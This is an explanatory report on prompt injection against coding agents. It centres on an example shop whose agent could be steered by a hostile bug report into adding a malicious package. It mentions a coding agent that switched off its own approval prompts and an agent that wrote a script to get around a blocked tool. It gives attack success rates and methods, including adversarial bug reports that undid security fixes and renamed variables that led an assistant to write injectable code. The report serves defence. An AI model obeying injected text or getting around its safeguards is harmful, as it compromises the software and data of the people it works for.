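The package result should worry the shop, since adding a package is what the man wants, but it doesn't give the shop's p. His text arrives in a report, and placement mattered even more for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.2% in a static document, 97.8% in an error message) than for GPT-5.4-mini. That comparison covered three actions, none of which was package installation, so these results don't show how often a plausible bug report would get a package installed.

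### The same attacks on 34 models

Bazinska and colleagues used their threat snapshots to compare models. They collected attacks through a game in which players tried to subvert ten fictional agents. Players saw a score after each attempt and could try again, so they could adapt their attacks. The game produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) scored above 75 out of 100, the threshold for moving up a level. The researchers picked 210 that worked best across seven models and ran them against 34 models, five times each.

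Their result is an average score between 0 and 1, not a success rate. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, which could mean that about a third of the attacks succeeded completely or that all of them got about a third of the way. The score is more useful for ranking models. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best despite being a small model, and size generally made little difference. Most models did better when they could reason before answering.

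The comparison used a fixed set of attacks, which the researchers had selected for their effect on seven particular models. Haiku 4.5 was not one of the seven, so its good score partly reflects the fact that nobody had tuned the attacks against it. However, the ranking changed little when the researchers selected the attacks differently. Most of the team worked at Lakera, a security company, and two members worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't cover newer ones.

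### What the laboratories report

AI laboratories publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacker is GPT-Red, an automated system that OpenAI built. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 compares several companies' models on a test by Gray Swan, a security company. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes that comparison. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the same card's results for an agent that uses a web browser.

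Older cards don't reflect today's risk, but they contain more detail about repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, for Opus 4.8. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from Anthropic.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated attacks, through outside content | 0.21% of queries | OpenAI |
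| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| History: GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 20.0% within 15 attempts | Schneier on Security |
| History: Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan | 0.5% at one attempt, 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| History: Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
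| History: Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding environment | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| History: Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| History: Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| History: Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser agent with safeguards, adaptive attacker | 1.4% of attacks | Anthropic |

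Models have become more resistant to these attacks. In Gray Swan's test, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest gain in agent safety was in resistance to injection, for both coding and browsing. OpenAI's failure rate for attacks through outside content fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

These low success rates call for some caution. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra was trained against the kind of attacker later used to test it. Gray Swan is an outside company, but its comparison between models was made public by Anthropic, whose model ranked first. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.9%, by the calculation that Isbarov and colleagues applied to five runs, and new kinds of attack could succeed more often.

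Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can adapt, by seeing how the model responded and revising the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers got past most of the published defences they faced, many of which had seemed nearly perfect in their original tests.

### Why one test's rate cannot be set against another's

Opus 4.5 has a rate of 63% in one row of the table and 1.4% in another, and both tests allowed 100 attempts. The 63% is the chance that at least one attempt in 100 succeeds. The 1.4%, from the browser agent test, is the share of all attacks that succeeded, so one success in 100 attempts would count as 1%. The browser agent also had safeguards around the model, without which its rate was 8.0%. The two headline figures therefore can't establish that browsing was far safer than whatever Gray Swan tested.

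Even when successes are counted the same way, the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort. Liu and colleagues took 20 of their attacks and varied the introduction. As many as 19 still worked after slight changes to its wording or position, but when they tested two versions with less of the framing, only one attack worked with the first and none with the second. In the game run by Bazinska and colleagues, the average attack in the published collection scored 0.18, while the 210 selected attacks scored 0.56. A low success rate may therefore reflect weak attacks more than a resistant model.

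The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In Cursor's automatic mode, instructions to gather information about the machine succeeded in 91.1% of cases, and instructions to send data out of it succeeded in 55.6%. The man's goal is easier than either in one respect, because the agent has a legitimate reason to add packages.

The success rate also depends on the software around the model. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the model, Liu and colleagues measured attack success rates of 69.1% in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Isbarov and colleagues tried to steal a token by putting the same instruction in a pull request's description on three platforms. The attack failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab and worked in all five on Hugging Face. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent gives the description as much authority as the project's own settings, but did not confirm this. Even for the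 same model, success can vary with how the injection enters the context. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted injections typed directly into the chat better than those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Permissions can change an attack's success rate even when the model behaves the same way. Liu and colleagues let the tools run every command without approval, and the pipelines in *GitInject* started the agent before any maintainer had looked at the pull request. If a developer had to approve each command, the same model might propose the same commands, but far fewer would run.

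A very low attack success rate can also mean that the agent has stopped being useful. When Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a strict written policy against sensitive actions, attacks succeeded in 6.0% of trials, but the agent completed only 60.7% of comparable harmless requests. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 11.3% and 20.7%. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the share of legitimate work the agent still completed.

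Most of these problems don't invalidate comparisons within a single test, so those comparisons can help the shop choose a model. To estimate its own p, the shop would have to test its own agent, with its own permissions, on reports like those the man would write.

### From a rate to an entry in the threat model

Suppose the shop has done that, and one report in a hundred misleads the agent. If the man can file only one report, p is 1%. If he can file n reports and each has the same independent chance p, the probability that at least one succeeds is

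P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one report fails. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives P, the chance that at least one succeeds. With p = 1% and n = 100, P is about 63%.

| Chance per attempt (p) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
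| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula can also be solved for n. To keep P below 5%, the shop can tolerate at most 5 hostile reports at p = 1% and 25 at p = 0.2%. A model five times as resistant therefore lets the shop tolerate about 20 more reports, which a patient attacker could file in an afternoon. The value of n should include hostile reports from every attacker.

The formula gives the chance of harm when p is replaced with p × q, where q is again the chance that a bad change gets past the harness, the tests and the reviewers. With p = 1% and q = 10%, a hundred reports give about a 10% chance of harm instead of 63%.

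The calculation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. In Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5, p is 4.7%, so the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success within 10 attempts, fairly close to the measured 33.6%. Within 100 attempts, it predicts 99%, but the measured figure was 63%.

A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Imagine 100 companies, where a poisoned report works one time in ten against the agents at 10 of them and never works against the other 90. The average rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of a break-in after 100 attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly get into the 10 weak companies and never into the rest, so the true average is 10%. Whenever targets differ like this, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the average chance of a break-in. A single company still can't assume its own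 risk is low, because it doesn't know whether it is one of the 10.

Repetition can also fail to help the attacker because the agent treats the same report the same way each time, as happened in every repeated run of *GitInject* on GitHub. Later attempts then add almost nothing. But an attacker who can see the shop's public repository learns whether his package went in, and can reword the next report accordingly. His fiftieth attempt may then be much more likely to succeed than his first, in which case the formula understates the risk.

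The expected number of successes is n × p, where n is the number of attempts and p is their average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 1,000 similar agents load a poisoned rule file and the average success rate is 0.2%, the attacker can expect about two successes, which may be enough if he doesn't care which company he gets into.

The shop would do better to enter a range in its threat model than a single figure such as "p = 1%", which would be false precision. Beside the range, it should record the model and harness tested, the number and kind of attempts, and the criterion for success. If it ran 100 trials and none succeeded, it should not enter zero, because the true rate could be as high as 3.7% by the same calculation as before.

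### Attacks outside the laboratory

The rates so far describe what happens once somebody attacks, while the field data mainly concern how often anybody does. In their 2026 article, Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 skills from public collections, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Among the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Attackers, and not only researchers, are therefore publishing such material. The scan doesn't show how many agents loaded the skills or what the agents did afterwards.

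Security companies also count the injection attempts that their filters detect on customers' systems. A rising count may mean more attacks, more customers or a more sensitive filter. It reveals very little about how often attacks succeed, because when a filter removes a text before the model reads it, nobody learns whether the model would have obeyed. The count also leaves out the attempts that the filter missed, so a filter that caught 900 of 1,000 attempts would report the same number as one that caught 900 of 10,000.

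The missed attacks, like EchoLeak, are also the most likely to have worked. A company that keeps no record of what its agent read may never discover them, so a lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none.

The trials in the shop's own row have a known number of attempts and a visible outcome, unlike a count of detections, but they cover only the attacks the developers thought to write.

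## Which controls does an attack on the agent call for?

The shop's trials can't cover every wording the man might try, so its developers would do well to choose controls as if one of his reports had already worked. He then chooses the model's next tool call, and the harm depends on whether the harness carries it out. David C rates the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases its designs on a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

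In the shop's formula for expected harm, training a model to resist injection lowers p, the probability that a report misleads it. Most of the controls below leave p unchanged and lower q, the probability that a harmful action gets through. Each changes only some fields in the shop's row.

### Permission to use a tool and permission to make a call

Suppose the shop's harness offers the model a tool called `add_package`, which takes a package name. Capability gating decides whether the agent may use this tool at all. The shop allows it because the agent sometimes needs new packages, but the same permission lets the agent add the man's package. Per-call authorisation decides whether the agent may make this particular call, with this package name, for this user. Checking that the name is valid text isn't enough, because a malicious package's name is valid text too. OpenAI's *Agent security in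 the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, a similar framework, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All of them limited which tools an agent could use, but by default none checked the values in a call against a policy and refused calls that didn't comply. Stripe's toolkit, for example, restricts the kinds of action and the reach of the access key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call these vulnerabilities, since the frameworks leave the check to the developers who use them. He did not examine the software on Stripe's servers.

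His remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tools. It first rejects calls to any tool that the policy doesn't list, then calls in which a restricted argument, such as an account number, isn't on the allowed list. For payments, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling. Some calls also need a unique key from outside the model, which limits repeats of the same action. ScopeGate rejects any call that fails a check or causes an error, and no language model takes part in the decision.

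ScopeGate refused the same fixed call that LangChain had carried out, which sent a merchant's money to an attacker. It also refused all 48 evasions that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, though an earlier version had let one through. The amount in that evasion was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". The test "is NaN greater than the ceiling?" is always false, so the payment passed. In another test, a model playing the attacker received the reason for each refusal and had 40 tries. It made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In a separate check, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls.

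The program's author ran these small tests with mock payments, and someone else might find an evasion beyond the 48 tested. The more serious limit for the shop is that per-call authorisation suits arguments it can list, such as approved packages, and no list can hold every acceptable piece of code. The agent can also add a package without calling `add_package`, by editing the file that lists the product's packages, so the harness has to compare that file before and after each edit. With that check in place, the control shortens the "Reachable actions" field of the shop's row, but harmful code that uses only approved packages can still get through.

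### Privileges that fall when the agent reads

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that reads emails from strangers should therefore have only the tools the shop would give a stranger.

The rule resembles a policy that Kenneth Biba described in the 1970s for protecting the integrity of data on shared computers. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, every program s and every file o has an integrity level, i(s) or i(o), which indicates how far the system trusts it. When the program reads the file, its level becomes

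i(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

and from then on it may write to a file only if i(o) ≤ i(s). The program's level thus records the least trustworthy thing it has read.

Suppose the shop gives level 2 to its developers' instructions, its repository and its passwords, and level 1 to customers' reports. The agent starts at level 2 and falls to level 1 when it opens the man's report.

| Action | Before the agent opens the report | After, under Biba's policy | After, under the rule David C recommends |
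|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the repository | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Reply to the customer in the tracker | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the passwords on the machine | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

The last row differs because Biba's policy protects only integrity. An agent at level 1 can still read a password and put it in a reply to the man. The newer rule removes the agent's right to read passwords because a customer has no such right, but it can't remove a password the agent has already read.

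Either version would stop the man's package, but it would also stop the agent from fixing bugs, because no customer may edit the repository. The agent can't regain its original level within the session, since the report stays in its context. Any note it saves after reading the report should be marked level 1, or the next session will start at level 2 with the man's text in its memory.

A workable version probably needs two agents. The first reads the report with a customer's privileges and passes a description of the fault to the second, which edits the code and never sees the report. A trustworthy checker, either a person or a program that accepts only a fixed format, has to check the description before the second agent receives it.

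*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds a related check into the software that runs an agent. Each operation can require a minimum level of integrity, and the software tracks the integrity level of the data behind the request. Permission to send secret data to someone doesn't raise that level, because secrecy and trustworthiness are separate properties. Across 33 test tasks, Zhang reports no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, out of 119 in each case, but cautions that the results describe only the configuration tested.

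Reducing privileges changes the field "Authority held while reading" from everything the agent can do to almost nothing. The remaining risk is now in the description that one agent passes to the other, which the man may still be able to influence.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A cruder check considers only which abilities an agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak needed all three: Copilot's access to internal documents, the attacker's email and the image link. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way in or no way to get the data out.

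The check is easy to apply, but it covers only theft through the agent. Suppose the shop makes its source code public and moves the passwords and all other private data out of the agent's reach. The trifecta is incomplete, so the man can't steal anything through the agent. But he can still get the agent to add his package, which then steals the customer data from the shop's web server, long after the agent has finished its work.

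Attackers have such goals in practice. Software Mansion's *Security*, a guide for users of coding agents, mentions a February 2026 incident involving the coding agent Cline. An issue filed by an attacker reached an automated AI workflow that had too much authority, and the attacker ended up publishing a malicious package. The guide extends the trifecta's third part to include "meaningful side effects" and argues that coding agents usually meet all three conditions by design, because the code they work on is itself private.

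Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers changes as well as theft. It says that, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

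The shop's agent has A because it reads reports and C because it edits code. Whether it has B depends on how the analyst reads the definition. A repository that feeds a live website is surely a sensitive system, even if anyone can read it, and on that reading the agent has all three properties. If B means only private data and the source code is public, the agent has two properties and passes. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels every combination of two "Safe".

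The rule also applies only "in a session". The shop could read reports in one session and edit code in the next, but a note saved from the first would carry the man's text into the second. The shop can therefore use the rule to identify its combination of "Authority held while reading" and "Reachable actions" as dangerous, but it needs a separate control for the "Persistence" field.

### Planning before reading

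Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees against injection. They describe six designs that give up some generality in return for more security.

| Design | What the harness does | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions, without seeing their results | Text in the user's own request can influence which listed action the model chooses |
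| Plan then execute | Makes the model fix its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model without dangerous tools read each document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
| Dual LLM | Keeps outside text away from the model that has tools, and gives it to one that has none | Change the value that the model without tools returns |
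| Code then execute | Has the model write a complete program, then runs it on the outside data | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence whatever the model did before the removal |

The best-known example of the code-then-execute design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. A planning model sees the user's request, but not the outside data, and writes a program. For the shop, the program might look like this:

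```
report = tracker.read(412)
page = reader("Which page is faulty?", report)
result = run_tests(page)
tracker.comment(412, result)
```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. `reader` is a separate model with no tools, and its answer goes into the variable `page` without passing through the planning model. As with a parameterised query, the command is complete before the stranger's text arrives. The man can make `reader` name the wrong page, but he can't add a line that edits the repository.

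Fixing the control flow in this way does not protect the data flow, because his text still determines the value of `page`. CaMeL therefore also tracks where values came from, so that a policy can block the use of a stranger's value in a sensitive call.

This program only investigates the fault. Repairing it is harder to plan in advance, because an agent usually has to read the code and the test results before it knows which file to change. That may be why Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list only the dual LLM design for a software engineering agent. In their safest version, a model without tools converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted description of the functions it covers, and the coding agent sees only this description. The format might, for example, limit names to 30 characters.

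The shop could do the same with bug reports. A model without tools would read the report and fill in a form with the page, the type of phone and the kind of fault, each chosen from a list. A program would reject anything else, so the form could not carry the man's recommendation of a package. This is the trustworthy check that the two-agent version of privilege reduction needs. It changes the "Channel" field from free text to a few fixed values.

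The drawback is that the coding agent loses everything the form can't express, including the customer's account of what happened, which is often the most useful part of a bug report. The man can also submit a false report that fits the form and send the agent looking for a fault that doesn't exist. That wastes time but doesn't get his package installed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such drawbacks but don't measure how many tasks the agents still complete.

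### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) does measure that cost. Its system lets the agent plan as it goes and checks each call the agent proposes, much as ScopeGate does, but it also considers where the call's arguments came from. The name refers to the capability, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy.

The model proposes a tool call and gives the call's purpose. A program then checks the request against a policy the developers wrote. The policy must permit this purpose for this tool, the agent must have obtained permission for any required earlier steps, and the new permission must not form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds. If the request passes these and several other checks, the program issues a signed token. In a sample policy for a bank, a token to send money covers one call and expires after 30 seconds. A gateway checks the token again just before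 the tool runs.

The policy also marks sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap records which values appeared in which source, and refuses a sensitive value that appears only in untrusted text. If the shop marked package names as sensitive, AgentCap would refuse the man's package because its name appears only in his report. It would accept the same name if the developer had typed it in the task.

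An agent can pass a token to a helper agent, but the token only lets the helper perform the same action on the same resource, with no more calls or time. This rules out delegation amplification.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo had 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones in banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent added 1,054 attacked tasks. The columns with arrows show results without AgentCap, then with it.

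| Test and model | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed during attacks | Loss of completed tasks when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

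The last column shows what the user loses even when nobody attacks. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that handles payments, but a team that loses one task in ten might be tempted to switch the checks off.

An older system, Progent, has the model write its own policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap. Suresh and Gao explain that Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had foreseen and so blocked legitimate calls. AgentCap avoids this partly because people wrote its policies, and the table doesn't account for that work.

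The zeros deserve some caution because each result comes from a single run, and the attacks were the same with and without AgentCap, so no attacker adapted to it. None of the AgentDojo tasks involved repairing software, and both benchmarks missed most of the working attacks when Isbarov and colleagues compared them with live build pipelines. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o targeted the text of the answer rather than a tool, used an argument the policy hadn't marked as sensitive, or arrived through a field not labelled as untrusted.

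The text of a code edit is an argument with the same problem. If the shop marked it as sensitive, the agent could hardly write anything new, but leaving it unmarked would let the man influence it. AgentCap also doesn't yet track where a value came from once the agent has saved it to memory, so the "Persistence" field doesn't change.

AgentCap's trust score could even help an attacker. Each agent's score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused call. After three refusals it is 0.27, below the default limit of 0.3, and AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions. Three reports that each provoked a forbidden call might therefore disable the shop's agent. That would be a denial of service, though much less serious than a malicious package on the server.

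### Limits on the machine

The checks described so far run when the harness receives a tool call. If the call runs a program, the harness can't monitor what the program then does. Coding agents write and run programs all the time, and the shop's agent could put the man's instructions in a test and then run it. Software Mansion gives the example of an agent that isn't allowed to use `curl`, a common program for fetching web pages, and writes a short Python script that does the same job.

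NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits, since it controls every program in the sandbox however the program started. The company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, approved places. This makes it hard to send out stolen data or to open a connection through which an attacker could control the machine.
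- Block writing to files outside the project's folder. Some of those files run automatically, for example whenever the user opens a command window.
- Block writing to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, including in the project's folder. These can start programs outside the sandbox or give the agent standing instructions.

NVIDIA would not let users approve exceptions to the last control from within the coding tool. Anyone who wants to change such a file would have to edit it by hand. This would have stopped the Copilot attack described earlier, in which the agent switched off its own approval prompts.

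For the shop, the network block mainly removes the effects under information disclosure. The two limits on writing shorten "Reachable actions" and help with "Persistence", because they stop the agent from planting instructions for later sessions in its instruction file. Notes in its memory may need a separate rule. The guidance also recommends keeping passwords out of the agent's environment, which protects them even if the network block has a gap.

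The same controls do less against the package. NVIDIA's guidance lets the agent write freely to the project's other files, which is where the man wants his change. The network block may not help either, because developers often approve connections to the public collection that holds their packages, and the man's package could be there too. NVIDIA expressly leaves the risks of manipulated output out of its guidance and treats them as the user's responsibility. A sandbox protects the developer's machine from the agent, but the agent's code leaves the sandbox when the shop deploys it.

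### An identity for the agent

In the shop's row, the man's change carries the developer's name because the agent works through the developer's account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes using a person's account this way as a common shortcut, along with access keys that never expire and permissions far broader than the task needs. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The credentials should be short-lived and limited to particular uses. NIST notes that existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 already provide much of this.

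On 27 October 2026, NIST followed this with ten tenets for agent identity systems, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. An agent should be accountable under its own identity, and an investigator should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should get involved when the stakes rise. What the agent may do should be separate from what it decides to try, the distinction behind ScopeGate and AgentCap. Its actions should go into a record that it can't alter.

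The tenets describe a goal, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans to demonstrate working examples and publish a practice guide.

For the shop, a separate identity removes the spoofing effect, since the change carries the agent's name. A record that the agent can't alter helps with repudiation, provided it includes what the agent had read. Narrow, short-lived credentials reduce "Authority held while reading". But the man didn't need to steal a credential or impersonate anyone, so a correctly identified agent with a token issued a minute ago for this repository can still add his package. According to Biometric Update, NIST's answer to the confused deputy combines four of these measures: controlled delegation, least privilege, policy separate from the agent's decisions, and access decisions that follow fixed rules.

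### Approval by a person

Many of these schemes send whatever the rules can't decide to a person for approval. This works best when the requests are rare and clear. If a developer gets one message a week that the agent is trying to add a package nobody at the company has used, they will probably look it up.

Coding agents usually ask for approval far more often than that. A single request to fix a bug can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and if even a tenth of those need approval, the developer faces dozens of prompts. NIST compares this to an attack on logins in which a thief who has a password sends the owner repeated confirmation requests until the owner taps "yes". An agent that asks too often gets its user into the same habit of approving requests, even when there is no attacker. NVIDIA also warns of this habit and recommends that each approval of a risky action, such as a network connection,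 cover only that instance.

Some products have responded by prompting users less often. Willison reported in 2026 that Anthropic had made auto mode, which skips many of these prompts, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users may well give each prompt more attention when there are fewer, but the harness then has to allow or block more actions itself, and the shop should test what it lets through.

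How well approval works also depends on what the person sees. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the agent's explanation of a command relied on the same forged comment that had misled the agent. A prompt that quotes only the agent's reasons can therefore repeat the attacker's argument. Showing the exact package name and its source would be safer. Prompts can also be used to steal passwords. NIST notes that agents can request them through MCP's feature for asking the user questions, although the protocol specifically warns against this.

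Agent libOS limits the damage from a careless click by making human approval an additional condition for a call. A person can stop a call that the rules permit, but can't authorise one for which the agent has no capability. In the shop's row, this kind of approval belongs under "Control" in addition to the list of approved packages, and "Remaining risk" should state how many prompts the developer sees in a day.

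Even an attentive developer can approve only the actions that trigger a prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a misled agent can write code that uses a malicious package and leave the installation to the developer, who will see the build fail and may well install whatever is missing. Similarly, the agent can write code that will send data to the attacker later. In both cases, the harness handles an ordinary edit, and the harmful action takes place outside its control.

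## How does harm pass between the agent and the system it builds?

An attacker who can't reach a program directly can try to attack whatever builds it, and programmers knew this long before coding agents existed. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes doing this to Unix, which he helped create. He targeted the C compiler, the program that turns source code into the binary file a computer runs.

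Thompson altered the compiler so that when it recognised the code of Unix's login command, it would produce a version that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this, so he added a second alteration. When the compiler recognised its own source, it would put both alterations into the new compiler. He could then compile the altered source once, install the result as the official compiler, and delete the alterations from the source. Every later compiler would still contain them, with "no trace in source anywhere". He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and added that he could have picked any other program that handles programs.

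SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software on its way to users. Its *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, sorts attacks by where the unwanted change enters. The last column of the table shows how an attacker could use the shop's agent for each kind of attack.

| Kind of threat | How the change enters | Older example | Through the shop's agent |
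|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone changes the source code against its producer's intent | An intruder submits code that nobody reviews | The agent edits the code because of a bug report |
| Build | The finished program changes although its source does not | Thompson's compiler | An attacker steals release credentials from the machine where the agent runs |
| Dependency | Outside software that the program needs brings the change with it | A popular package turns malicious | The agent adds the man's package |

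Thompson needed the power to install a new official compiler, but the man needs only the bug report form, because text can steer an agent. An agent also reads much more than a compiler, which ignores the comments in code. The agent reads those comments along with documentation, bug reports, logs and web pages, and any of them can change what it writes.

An agent normally produces source code, which a person can read, while Thompson's backdoor existed only in the binary. This makes the agent's work easier to check, but only if somebody reads the code. SLSA recommends that two people review every change, including changes from automated accounts. It also warns that someone who controls a robot account with review rights can propose a change from one account and approve it from the other. The shop therefore shouldn't count an agent as a reviewer if the man's text can reach it. SLSA does not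 currently address reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or harmful changes that look harmless to a reviewer who reads them.

### Altered code

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested a plan very close to the man's. They had a small language model write 51 hostile bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects. For the reports that asked to undo a security fix, the prompt called for the sloppy style of an annoyed developer. SWE-agent, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a patch for each report. Two security specialists judged that 46 of the 51 patches did what the attacker wanted.

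| Aim of the report | Reports | Reached the aim | Patches that failed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Insert insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Add test code that could leak secrets | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Waste effort or add irrelevant material | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The overall rate of 90% includes the 13 reports in the bottom row, some of which only got the agent to add a file with the digits of pi spelled out in English. Of the 38 reports meant to weaken security, 33 succeeded, or 87%. The model dates from May 2025, so the shop shouldn't use either figure as its p.

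One of the reports concerned Django, a framework for building websites. The report gave the public catalogue number of a vulnerability that Django's developers had fixed, claimed that the fix broke legitimate pages, and listed the lines to delete. The agent deleted them. GitHub Copilot's automatic review of the patch described part of the deleted check as "now-unused".

The shop's list of approved packages would not have stopped this, because the patch adds no packages. Half of the patches meant to undo a security fix failed ordinary tests. The shop could probably raise that share by writing a test for every security fix and blocking the agent from editing those tests.

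Filters did poorly. The best, a general-purpose model called o4-mini prompted to look for anything suspicious, flagged 24 of the 51 reports. Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to detect harmful requests, flagged none. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, found nothing wrong with any of the patches. Copilot's reviews included security comments on 30 of the patches, but a person would still have had to judge those comments, and Copilot hid some by default because it had low confidence in them.

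Przymus and colleagues also calculated that a hostile report cost about $0.0003 to write, while the best filter cost about $0.003 per report and the agent about $0.87 per patch. For one dollar, an attacker could write over 3,000 reports, which would cost the shop nearly $3,000 to process. A limit on reports per customer would remove most of this advantage. An experienced developer found the reports plausible at first glance, but a closer look would have exposed most of them.

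An attacker can also influence the code an assistant writes without giving it any instructions. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) assumes a malicious contributor who has permission to change a project's code. In the demonstration, the contributor renames a variable from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`, which doesn't change how the program works. But when a colleague asks GitHub Copilot to write a search page in the same file, Copilot reads the new name as part of the surrounding code and writes a query that is open to SQL injection. With the old name, it wrote a safe query. The researchers reported this to GitHub and believe the company has since fixed this particular case.

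They then automated the search for such renamings and ran it against eight models on a set of security-related programming tasks. An attack counted only if the model's new code still passed every functional test but failed a security test. On average, this happened in 52% of the tasks that a model had originally solved correctly. The rate was 50% for GPT 4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, both now old. In the three cases they examined closely, the model had left out a safety check, which is harder for a reviewer to notice than a suspicious line.

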